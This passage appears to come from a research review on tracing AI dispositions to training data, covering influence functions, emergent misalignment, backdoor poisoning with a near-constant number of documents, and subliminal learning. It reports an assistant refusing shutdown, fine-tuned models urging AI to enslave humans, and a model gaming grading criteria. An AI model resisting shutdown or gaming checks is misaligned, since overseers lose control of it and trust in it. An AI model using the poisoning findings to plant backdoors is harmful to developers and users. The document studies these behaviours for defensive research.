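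In an experiment described by Matlin and colleagues, Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to trace a small model's toxic language to its training documents. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the corpus reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. High scores had gone to harmful passages but also to common function words and odd tokens in harmless text, so the results are partly due to poor identification of the responsible documents, as well as to influence being spread over many documents.

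Matlin and colleagues warn that the sum of individual scores need not equal the effect of removing the whole group. If a thousand documents teach the same lesson, removing any one of them changes almost nothing because 999 remain, but removing them all could eliminate the behaviour. The sum would then understate the effect of frequency. It also depends on the sizes of the scores, which are less well tested than their order. If EK-FAC exaggerates every score by the same factor, the comparison between reports and thrillers still holds, but nobody has shown that its errors are so uniform.

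A fairer comparison would classify a random sample of the corpus by kind and estimate the mean influence of each kind, instead of inspecting the top of a list. The sample would have to be large. If the influence of individual reports had a standard deviation of 0.05, a sample of 10,000 reports would give their mean with a standard error of 0.0005, half the 0.001 the researcher was trying to measure.

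## Which documents are traced to model dispositions

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to look for the origins of an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. In the conversation they studied, a user tells the assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant does not consent, and writes that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue doing both. The researchers applied the influence formula to at least 10 million passages of pretraining text to find those that made this reply more probable.

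### A computer named Hal

The results depended on the size of the model. For the model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One is about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing" without a bishop. Another argues that a coalition government has no right to "continue existing".

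For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the conversation but resembled it in theme. The highest-ranked comes from a science fiction story in which a crew is about to leave behind a ship's computer named Hal. Hal tells them that it enjoys working with human beings, asks why they can't stay, and then goes silent during the countdown. In the second-ranked passage, a man dying of thirst in a desert encounters a snake. In a separate search limited to passages that shared words with the conversation, the top result was a quarrel between the body parts of someone with a chronic illness.

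Only one of these three passages is about a machine. If the ranking is right, the model's reply draws on text about anyone facing an ending. A count of stories in which an AI resists being switched off would probably leave out all three, since even Hal is abandoned more than shut down in this scene.

Most of the other top passages for the large model were science fiction about humanlike machines, often ones that want to survive. Grosse and colleagues also traced two replies in which the assistant played a dangerous AI, one that planned to produce endless paperclips and one that aimed to acquire resources. Nearly all the top passages for these replies were articles about the risks of powerful AI. In one article, the writer warns that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to disable its off switch. So text written to warn people about a behaviour may also make a model more likely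 to produce it.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating a kind of character, not planning for its own survival. They found no near-copies of its sentences in the training text and no influential passages about complex plans. They call the lack of such passages weak evidence against planning, because an ability to plan could come from many passages, none of which would rank highly for influence.

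The match in theme is partly a product of selection, because Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but it is unclear whether they are errors or real effects. The method was also sensitive to word order. In a test with an invented country and its first president, a training sentence that named the president before the office had no more influence than the name alone. In a set of English sentences with Chinese translations, putting the Chinese first cut the influence on an English-to-Chinese translation from 0.116 to 0.030. A story that opens with a machine's refusal and only later explains that its owners wanted to switch it off might therefore score low, even if it did affect the model during training.

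Influence was spread over many passages, but among the most influential passages for the shutdown reply, it followed a power law with a tail so heavy that its standard deviation is infinite. The average influence of a sample of documents can therefore change a great deal depending on whether the sample includes a few extreme passages, which makes it harder to compare kinds of document by their averages.

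The calculation also leaves out post-training. Grosse and colleagues analysed four pretrained models, all smaller than the fine-tuned assistant that gave the reply. Their results concern how the assistant became able to give such a reply, not why it gave that reply rather than another.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines openly documented models, including OLMo 3, after each stage of training to see where sycophancy arises. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views. It arose mainly in pretraining and in training on example conversations, and preference training had a secondary role. A search limited to pretraining text would miss part of the origin of such a disposition.

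### Documents that contain the answer and documents that show the method

A disposition applies to many situations, so the documents that produce it should influence a model's answers across many situations. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this for mathematical reasoning. They took two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions required doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line, or solving an equation.

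The answer to a factual question appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although the 5 million documents contained some of the answers. Text that showed how to solve such problems ranked highly instead. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger.

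A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, after an adjustment for how predictable the answer was.

In the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, so it is too simple to say that reasoning depends on many documents and facts on few. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to learn it, but they note that the result could also be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question. The researchers searched only a sample of the pretraining text, so they could have missed rare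 but highly influential documents.

Comparing how documents rank across different questions would be a useful test for dispositions. If a general tendency makes a model refuse to be shut down in a laboratory, a bank and a warehouse, the same documents should rank highly for all three refusals. Grosse and colleagues traced only one shutdown conversation, so their results can't show whether they do.

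Sindlinger and colleagues later objected that earlier studies of pretraining data, including this one, never checked whether the high-scoring documents had the property that mattered or just another that often accompanies it. When they retrained models without the sentences that supported particular facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. Even for facts, then, the documents that contain the answer may be less necessary than they seem.

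*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives some causal support to the idea that models learn general methods from text. In its experiments, models with up to 1.3 billion parameters learned faster and performed better on language, code and informal mathematics if they first trained on abstract data. However, "procedural" here means that simple algorithms generated the data, whereas Ruis and colleagues use the word for ordinary documents that explain or apply a method.

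### Villains on the web

More recent research on the origins of bad behaviour has concentrated on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a model they had trained to write insecure code began to argue that AI should enslave humanity. Training on bad medical or financial advice can have the same effect. The harmful behaviour counts as a disposition because the training examples don't cover most of the situations in which it appears.

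One explanation is that the model learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning makes those representations more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the web pages that such representations might come from. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into many features (at least 131,000 here). Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text, such as sarcasm or requests to ignore safety rules.

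Researchers fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on either sound advice or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on sound advice almost never did. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions were more active in the misaligned models.

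To find out which features could cause the behaviour, Vetter and colleagues amplified them one at a time in the well-behaved models. About a fifth of the 126 features they selected produced misaligned answers. The strongest, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, produced them 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Randomly chosen features almost never did, which is good evidence that some of the selected features control the behaviour.

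The link from the features to documents is weaker. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature on average. Some features responded to fictional villains, and others to accounts of domination and abuse. The sarcasm features responded to mocking or cynical writing on almost any subject. Many of the top documents were political blogs, opinion pieces and fan pages about fictional characters.

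This ranking measures how much a document resembles whatever the feature responds to. Unlike an influence function, it doesn't estimate the document's effect during training. The documents also came from an open corpus used in place of the models' own training data, which is not public. Because the sample contained equal numbers of documents on each of 24 topics, it gives little indication of how common such text is on the web, and so can't help distinguish the effects of frequency from those of salience.

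Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 highly ranked documents and had a model write a prompt that each might answer. In one version of the data, the answer was the original human-written text with web clutter removed. In another, a model used the document as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. They also made synthetic pairs of this kind from randomly chosen documents. These are the rates of misaligned answers at the highest learning rate they used:

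| Training data | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text of the selected documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic pairs based on the selected documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

Synthetic pairs based on the selected documents had more effect than those based on random ones, so the content of the documents mattered. Pairs based on documents for Gemma 3's feature also worked on Gemma 2, and vice versa. But the human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues conclude that a harmful theme is not enough, and that the question-and-answer structure or the style of model-written text must also contribute. They did not separate the effects of structure and style.

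Their figures leave the size of this difference uncertain. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, and 73% of Gemma 2's answers were incoherent after training on the human-written text, compared with 16% after training on the synthetic pairs. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share for Gemma 2 was about 8.6% with the human-written text and 7.5% with the synthetic pairs. For Gemma 3 it was 6.7% and 11.5%. At the lowest learning rate, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 2.5% of the time after training on the human-written text and 2.1% after the synthetic pairs. Coherent answers from a model that mostly produces nonsense are an unusual sample, so these comparisons don't reverse the finding. But the human-written text may have appeared weaker partly because training on it made so many answers incoherent.

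### Resemblance and cause

The human-written documents could have helped form the villainous features during pretraining even if they can't make a finished assistant misaligned. The failed experiment doesn't rule this out, because the model read far more than a thousand documents in pretraining and had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

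The successful experiment doesn't show that these documents shaped the model either. A feature might have developed from other text and respond to these documents only because they resemble it. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational, and say that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining or midtraining, which they could not afford.

They also suggest that the synthetic pairs may link a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, rather than teach it a new one. This would fit the experiment by Jang and colleagues in which a model could use newly learned capitals in a list only if earlier examples had shown it how to connect the two. On this view, the model learns a character from a large body of stories about villains, and a much smaller set of examples determines whether the assistant plays it. Frequency could matter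 for learning the character, and salience for linking it to the assistant.

The choice of query causes another problem for attribution. An influence function usually explains one particular answer, so it may favour documents that share the wording of that answer, as happened with the small model's passages about "existing". Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a direction inside the model that represents a trait such as evil or sycophancy. If $a(x)$ is the model's internal state when it processes a text $x$, and $v$ is the direction, then

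$$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

measures how strongly the trait is present, and the method estimates how each training example changes $f_v$.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad advice, insecure code, faulty mathematics or objectionable opinions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a judge rate how evil it was. The new method reduced the trait more than ordinary influence functions did. A much simpler method, which only checks how strongly each example activates the direction, was often about as good as ordinary influence functions and 20 times faster. Resemblance can therefore help identify causes when the candidates are examples from the model's own recent fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues' documents, by contrast, may never have been in the models' training data.

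### How unequal the examples are

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether emergent misalignment depends on which harmful examples a model is trained on or only on how many. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on each of several sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about careers, cars or education, then asked each resulting model 44 questions, ten times each. To estimate influence, they compared the gradients of a model's more and less misaligned answers to the same question, which largely cancels out features common to all the answers, such as being in English.

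They removed a fifth of the examples, trained the original model again on the rest, and repeated this 12 times for each condition with different random settings. These are the approximate results for career advice:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random fifth | 45% |
| The most influential fifth | 40% |
| The least influential fifth | 55% |
| The most harmful fifth, according to a safety classifier | Little change |
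| The least harmful fifth, according to the same classifier | 47% |

Removing 1,180 random examples made almost no difference, so the dataset contained far more bad advice than was needed to misalign the model. Beyond some point, the number of examples had stopped mattering, though the choice of examples still had a moderate effect. Even without its most influential fifth, the dataset produced a badly misaligned model.

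The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained models on small subsets. A random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced roughly as much misalignment as the full set. Depending on which 5% they chose, the misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60%. They also divided the examples into ten equal groups by estimated influence and trained a model on each. The most influential group gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points lower. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order, so the scores were informative beyond a few extreme cases.

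A single pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. But when Paulo and colleagues trained the model on the most influential 1% for as many steps as on the full set, or about a hundred passes, this reproduced most of the misalignment. The least influential 1%, repeated as often, barely raised the misalignment rate. This is some of the clearest evidence that a few examples can have a disproportionate effect on a disposition, at least if they are repeated many times at the end of training.

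How harmful an example looked was a less reliable guide to its effect on the model. The safety classifier, WildGuard, identified some of the influential examples, but on career advice it was clearly worse than influence scores at choosing what to remove. All the examples in that test were harmful, which put WildGuard at a disadvantage because it had to rank them by degree, so Paulo and colleagues also tried a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard then ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for the influence scores. Even so, removing data by influence score worked at least as well as removing it by WildGuard's ranking. An example's content evidently doesn't determine its effect on the model, so a classifier can detect bad advice almost perfectly without perfectly identifying the examples that do the most damage.

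Paulo and colleagues could not identify what made some examples more influential. An example's length and average surprisal both predicted its influence poorly. The surprisal result counts against surprise as the explanation here, although examples of the same kind of bad advice may not differ much in how surprising they are. The researchers also had a model rate the examples for how wrong, overconfident, subtle and potentially harmful they were, and for how vulnerable the user seemed. Influence was moderately correlated with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. Experiments that rewrite the same content in different styles test such properties better.

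Influence also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different random settings, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for the other two subjects. Removing examples from OLMo's training data according to another model's scores worked less well than using OLMo's own. Some of the disagreement may come from estimation errors. But if it is mostly real, no list of salient documents will be right for every model, and a developer could not simply copy another laboratory's.

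These results come from fine-tuning on a few thousand similar examples. Pretraining text is far larger and more varied, and is followed by much more training. The least influential examples were also less effective at teaching the narrow task. After training on only the least influential fifth, the model gave bad advice in the original subject just under 80% of the time, down from 95%. Some examples may therefore be better at teaching everything in the dataset, not just misalignment.

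### An editing campaign on Wikipedia

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits that volunteers made to 115 Wikipedia pages, partly to change how the public sees animal welfare. The edits added sourced information about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and other subjects. The researchers, who disclose affiliations with animal welfare research organisations, conclude that the campaign measurably shapes how language models handle these topics.

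They first used TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They took 36 edited passages about animal welfare and paired each with a passage from the same page on another subject, such as the company's history. They then ranked these 72 passages for 80 queries about animal welfare, such as one about a supermarket's policy on eggs. The edited passages made up 68% of the top five, where chance would give 50%. For 90 general queries about the same companies and people, they made up 52%.

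They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 236 documents, half of them edits and half random Wikipedia text, and estimated each document's influence with MAGIC. They repeated this with five different training orders. The ten most influential documents for the animal welfare queries were edits every time. For the general queries, four to six of the ten were edits.

Half of the documents were about animal welfare and half were about other things, so these results mainly show that text about a subject influences predictions about that subject. The comparison documents included no writing on animal welfare by anyone else, so the study can't separate the campaign's effect from the topic's. Both methods also rely on gradients, so a comparison with a different type of method would have been more persuasive. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone who wants a particular result could choose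 the attribution method that produces it.

In a further test, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the edits and another on the random text. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the animal welfare text, the model trained on the edits scored 8.4, the model trained on the random text 12.4 and the original model 11.9. The abstract describes this text as held out from training, but in the paper's account of the experiment, both fine-tuned models were tested on the same two sets of documents used for fine-tuning. Part of the improvement may therefore be memorization.

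None of these tests measured the model's stance. A model that has learned to predict sentences about a restaurant's broken promise on cage-free eggs might defend the restaurant, criticise it or report the facts when asked about it. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot would say.

The edits that repeatedly ranked near the top contained specific commitments, dates and named critics, while scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not rank consistently. This may be an effect of salience, with concrete text influencing a model more. But many of the queries were about particular companies' policies, and a passage that sets out such a policy is bound to help predict the answer.

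Brazilek and colleagues also argue that the edits already influence the largest models, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and news reports repeat the same information. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. This estimate compares the sizes of two pretraining corpora, but the MAGIC and perplexity results come from fine-tuning on 236 documents, 118 of them edits. In a corpus of a billion documents, those edits would make up about 0.00001%. The Hubble experiments found that one extra copy of a passage left almost no detectable trace, even in a far smaller corpus. Any influence on the largest models therefore probably depends much more on how often other sources repeat the information than on the edits themselves.

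## Hidden behaviours planted with few documents

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the prompt contains a certain cue, such as an unusual phrase. Security researchers study backdoors because anyone can publish text that a developer might later collect from the web. Their experiments also provide evidence about frequency, because the researchers know how many documents taught the behaviour and can vary that number independently of corpus size.

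### A number instead of a percentage

Researchers used to describe planted text as a share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and planted text that made up 0.1% of the training data. Three of the four behaviours they tried to plant were still measurable after post-training. The simplest, producing gibberish after a cue, survived even at 0.001%. But all the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given share always meant the same amount of planted text. The experiment therefore couldn't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share.

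Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a cue with gibberish. To test a model, they added the cue to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of its output rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

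With 100 documents, the behaviour didn't appear at any size. With 250, it appeared at every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Without the cue, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, a tiny part of even the smallest corpus. These are the figures for the main runs, which used about 20 training tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the 250 documents | Average text between two of them |
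|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The larger models in this table were also trained on more text, so they might learn from fewer examples, which would cancel out the dilution. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. The amount of clean text made little difference over that fourfold range.

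The number of planted documents needed is only roughly constant across corpus sizes. The corpora in the table differ in size by a factor of about 22, and for both the smallest and the largest, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. If the threshold grew with the 0.3 power of corpus size, it would rise by a factor of 2.5 over that range, and the experiment could miss it. The results during training are better evidence that the number is roughly constant. Models of different sizes acquired the behaviour after seeing about the same number of planted documents, and with 500 documents the results for all model sizes overlapped throughout training.

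Fine-tuning gave similar results over a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a cue. It needed between 50 and 90 examples to do so more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. With the published constants, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises that number by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit just as well.

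The number of examples needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a 4-billion-parameter model a hidden action. A few hundred examples were never enough, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success again tracked the number of examples and had no consistent relation to their share of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used planted pretraining documents to teach models a more complex behaviour, taking one fixed unwanted action while working as agents. At the lowest share they tested, the corpus contained 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many as Souly's 250. With the cue present and 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model took the action at least once on only 1.4% of prompts. So 250 documents are not enough for every behaviour. These models all trained on 100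 billion tokens, so the results don't show whether a more complex behaviour also needs a constant number of documents.

### Bunching and forgetting

In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch to German after a cue. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

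The exception was that the model needed to see more planted examples in total when a batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on the planted material. Each batch produces only one update, so fifty similar examples in the same batch update the model once instead of fifty times. If this is right, putting copies in the same batch can weaken the effect of each one. This is still a hypothesis, since they didn't vary the number of updates separately.

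The amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference to how quickly it learned the behaviour. Snapshots from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches were each trained at the same learning rate on only planted examples. All three learned the behaviour within about four batches.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. After at least 1,700 more steps, the models switched language less often. The speed of the decline depended on how the planted examples had originally been mixed with clean ones, even though every version had started with nearly perfect success. Souly and colleagues had only three versions to compare, so they drew no rule from this.

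Examples that opposed the behaviour reduced it much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This fine-tuning almost eliminated the behaviour in Pythia, and about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Why a planted behaviour resists dilution

These results seem to conflict with the Hubble experiments, in which Wei and colleagues found that models memorized less from the same number of copies when the corpus was five times larger. Both groups held model size fixed and varied the corpus by a similar factor, so the ability of larger models to learn from fewer examples can't be the whole explanation. That ability probably contributes to the constancy across sizes, since Hubble's larger model needed fewer copies than its smaller one, and Hu and colleagues found that their planted behaviour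 was much more common in larger models trained on the same data.

Conditional frequency is a more popular explanation, but it can't explain on its own why one effect fades and the other doesn't. If the cue appears only in planted documents, gibberish follows it nearly 100% of the time, however much other text the corpus contains. The same was true of Hubble's inserted passages.

The difference may lie in how much the rest of the corpus disturbs what the model has learned. Let $\theta$ measure how far the model has moved towards the planted behaviour, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each planted document covers 1% of the remaining distance. If clean text leaves $\theta$ alone, then after $n$ documents

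$$\theta = 1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is 63% after 100 documents and 92% after 250, whatever the size of the corpus. Now suppose that the clean text between two planted documents undoes 2% of the progress. Then $\theta$ levels off at

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.98} \approx 34\%.$$

With five times as much clean text in each gap, it levels off at about 10%. So the same learning process is sensitive to dilution if clean text changes the same parameters as the planted documents, and otherwise depends only on the number of planted documents.

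A rare cue has little in common with ordinary text, whereas a passage from a book consists of common words that the model also uses in other ways. Training on other text would therefore disturb Souly's cue less than Hubble's passages. The slow decay under clean training fits this account, but neither group measured the disturbance directly, so it remains a conjecture. It also implies that the number of planted documents needed should eventually rise if the corpus grows large enough, since clean text did erode the behaviour somewhat.

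The two tasks also differ in what the model must learn. All 250 of Souly's documents teach one short rule, that gibberish follows the cue, and the gibberish can be different every time. To recite a Hubble passage, a model has to store a particular sequence of words that no other passage helps it learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and leave this question to future work.

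Part of the conflict may come from the measurements. Hubble's dilution is visible mainly when a passage has between a few and a few dozen copies. With 256 copies, book passages already scored near-perfectly on the larger corpus, so a smaller corpus could not have improved the score. Souly and colleagues used a similar number, 250 documents. If Hubble had tested only 100 and 256 copies and recorded only success or failure, it might also have reported a near-constant number. However, Souly and colleagues also tracked the gradual rise in perplexity, which followed a similar course in large and small models. Neither group measured both kinds of text on the same scale.

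Souly's models also had little training text for their size, at most about 40 tokens per parameter. Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model had about 62 on the larger corpus, and a model of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 3, has nearly 1,900. It is an extrapolation to say that 250 documents would still be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model trained on that much text.

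Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a model with a single artificial neuron to find how strong a cue must be when planted examples make up a fraction $\pi$ of the data. The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron can't learn new features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can learn to detect the cue. Cutting the planted share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a cue a hundred times as strong in the first case and ten times as strong in the second. They confirmed both exponents on simulated data and image classifiers, and present the result as a mechanism consistent with Souly's finding. It shows how learning to detect the cue could reduce the effect of dilution, but it doesn't explain why the required number of planted examples should be constant, because both formulas depend on the share of planted examples and not on their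 number.

Planted text without a cue behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a.$$

In a smooth model near its optimum, the exponent $a$ would be 2, so doubling the corrupted share would quadruple the damage. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They compared corrupted and clean models at the same number of tokens, so count and share rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, general quality fell gradually as the amount of corrupted text increased, with no sign that a small fixed number of documents was enough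 to cause the loss.

### When clean examples strengthen a trait

In all these experiments, clean text either has little effect on the planted behaviour or weakens it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean text strengthens it. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. Training on such lists can pass on a trait of the model that wrote them, an effect known as subliminal learning, but this copy never answered in German.

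When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean number lists, which the original model had written for other users, the new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The extra training steps didn't cause this, because training on the 5,000 planted lists alone for just as many steps produced no German. A shortage of planted lists doesn't explain the failure without clean lists either, because using twenty times as many planted lists alone produced German at most 4% of the time.

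Neither the number of planted lists nor their share of the dataset can explain this. The trait became stronger as the share fell from 100% to about 5%, while the number stayed at 5,000. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was highest, at 59%, when 30% of the lists were planted, and was zero when all or none were.

Conditional frequency explains the result better, as long as it is measured for the condition the model has learned. In both datasets, 100% of the lists written for Michael come from the German-speaking model. Across all requests to continue a list, that model's share falls from 100% in the first dataset to about 5% in the second. The name and the task always occur together in the first dataset, so the model can't learn from it which of them goes with the trait. The second dataset adds clean lists, where the task appears without the trait, which leaves only the name as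 an explanation.

The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 600 requests for the name of a bird from a user called Michael, answered with names that went out of use long ago. The model then answered 8% of Michael's unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the rate rose to 72%. (A second model judged the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient.) An image classifier showed a similar effect.

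Their experiment on misaligned behaviour is the most relevant to dispositions. The planted examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for a task under an instruction to do whatever would pass the grading. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction. Each dataset had 970 examples. When every example was planted, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the grading instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were planted, or about 194, the rate was higher, at 15.7%. Under the normal instruction the rate stayed at 4.5%.

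The clean examples had to resemble the planted ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data produced no German and had almost no effect in the bird experiment. In the misalignment experiment, general instruction data gave a rate of 9.7% and mathematics problems gave 6.0%. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 planted ones to acquire the trait, and with so few planted lists, adding even more clean ones weakened it. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier subliminal-learning study in which the transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a model without the trait. Clean data can therefore strengthen a trait through contrast in some mixtures and weaken it through dilution in others.

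### A regression with two possible causes

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with *ridge regression*, which fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let $x$ be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task, and $y$ the part it attributes to the name. Each of the $n_p$ planted examples contains both and shows the full trait, which we can set at 1. Each of the $n_c$ clean examples contains only the task and shows none of the trait. If the clean task is identical to the planted one, the model minimises

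$$n_p(1-x-y)^2 + n_c x^2 + ax^2 + cy^2.$$

The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. The constant $c$ is much larger than $a$ because the model has to change more to make its behaviour depend on the name, which is one word, than on the task, which fills the whole prompt. Clarke and colleagues use $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ as an illustration.

Without clean examples, the fit is nearly the same however the trait is divided between $x$ and $y$, as long as they add up to nearly 1. The penalty therefore determines the division, and it is smallest when the name's share is $50/1{,}550$, or about 3%. Nearly all of the trait is then tied to continuing number lists, which never happens in an ordinary conversation, so the trait seems to be missing.

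The term $n_c x^2$ has the same form as the penalty on the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples is thus like raising $a$ from 50 to 100,050, and it becomes far cheaper to attribute the trait to the name. Setting the slopes with respect to $x$ and $y$ to zero gives

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}.$$

For clean examples that match the planted task only partly, the formula has $qn_c$ in place of $n_c$, where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Some values show how it behaves:

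| Planted examples | Clean examples | Part of the trait attributed to the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 100,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000, same task | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated task | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000, same task | 25% |

The formula reproduces the pattern in the experiment, but its 76% is not a prediction of the experiment's 72%, because the constants are illustrative and the two figures measure different things. In both, adding matching clean examples strengthens the effect, while adding unrelated ones or only more planted examples does not. Too few planted examples limit the effect however much clean data there is.

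Internal measurements of the models support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how an instruction to speak German changes the original model's internal state, then checked how far each fine-tuned model had moved in that direction. A model trained only on planted lists had moved slightly towards German for Michael and other users alike. A model trained on the mixture had moved six times as far for Michael, and hardly at all for anyone else.

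The regression does not explain some of the results. A different 4-billion-parameter model learned the trait without clean examples once it had about 50,000 planted ones, although the formula predicts that no number would be enough. That model never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, and the formula does not account for the choice of optimiser.

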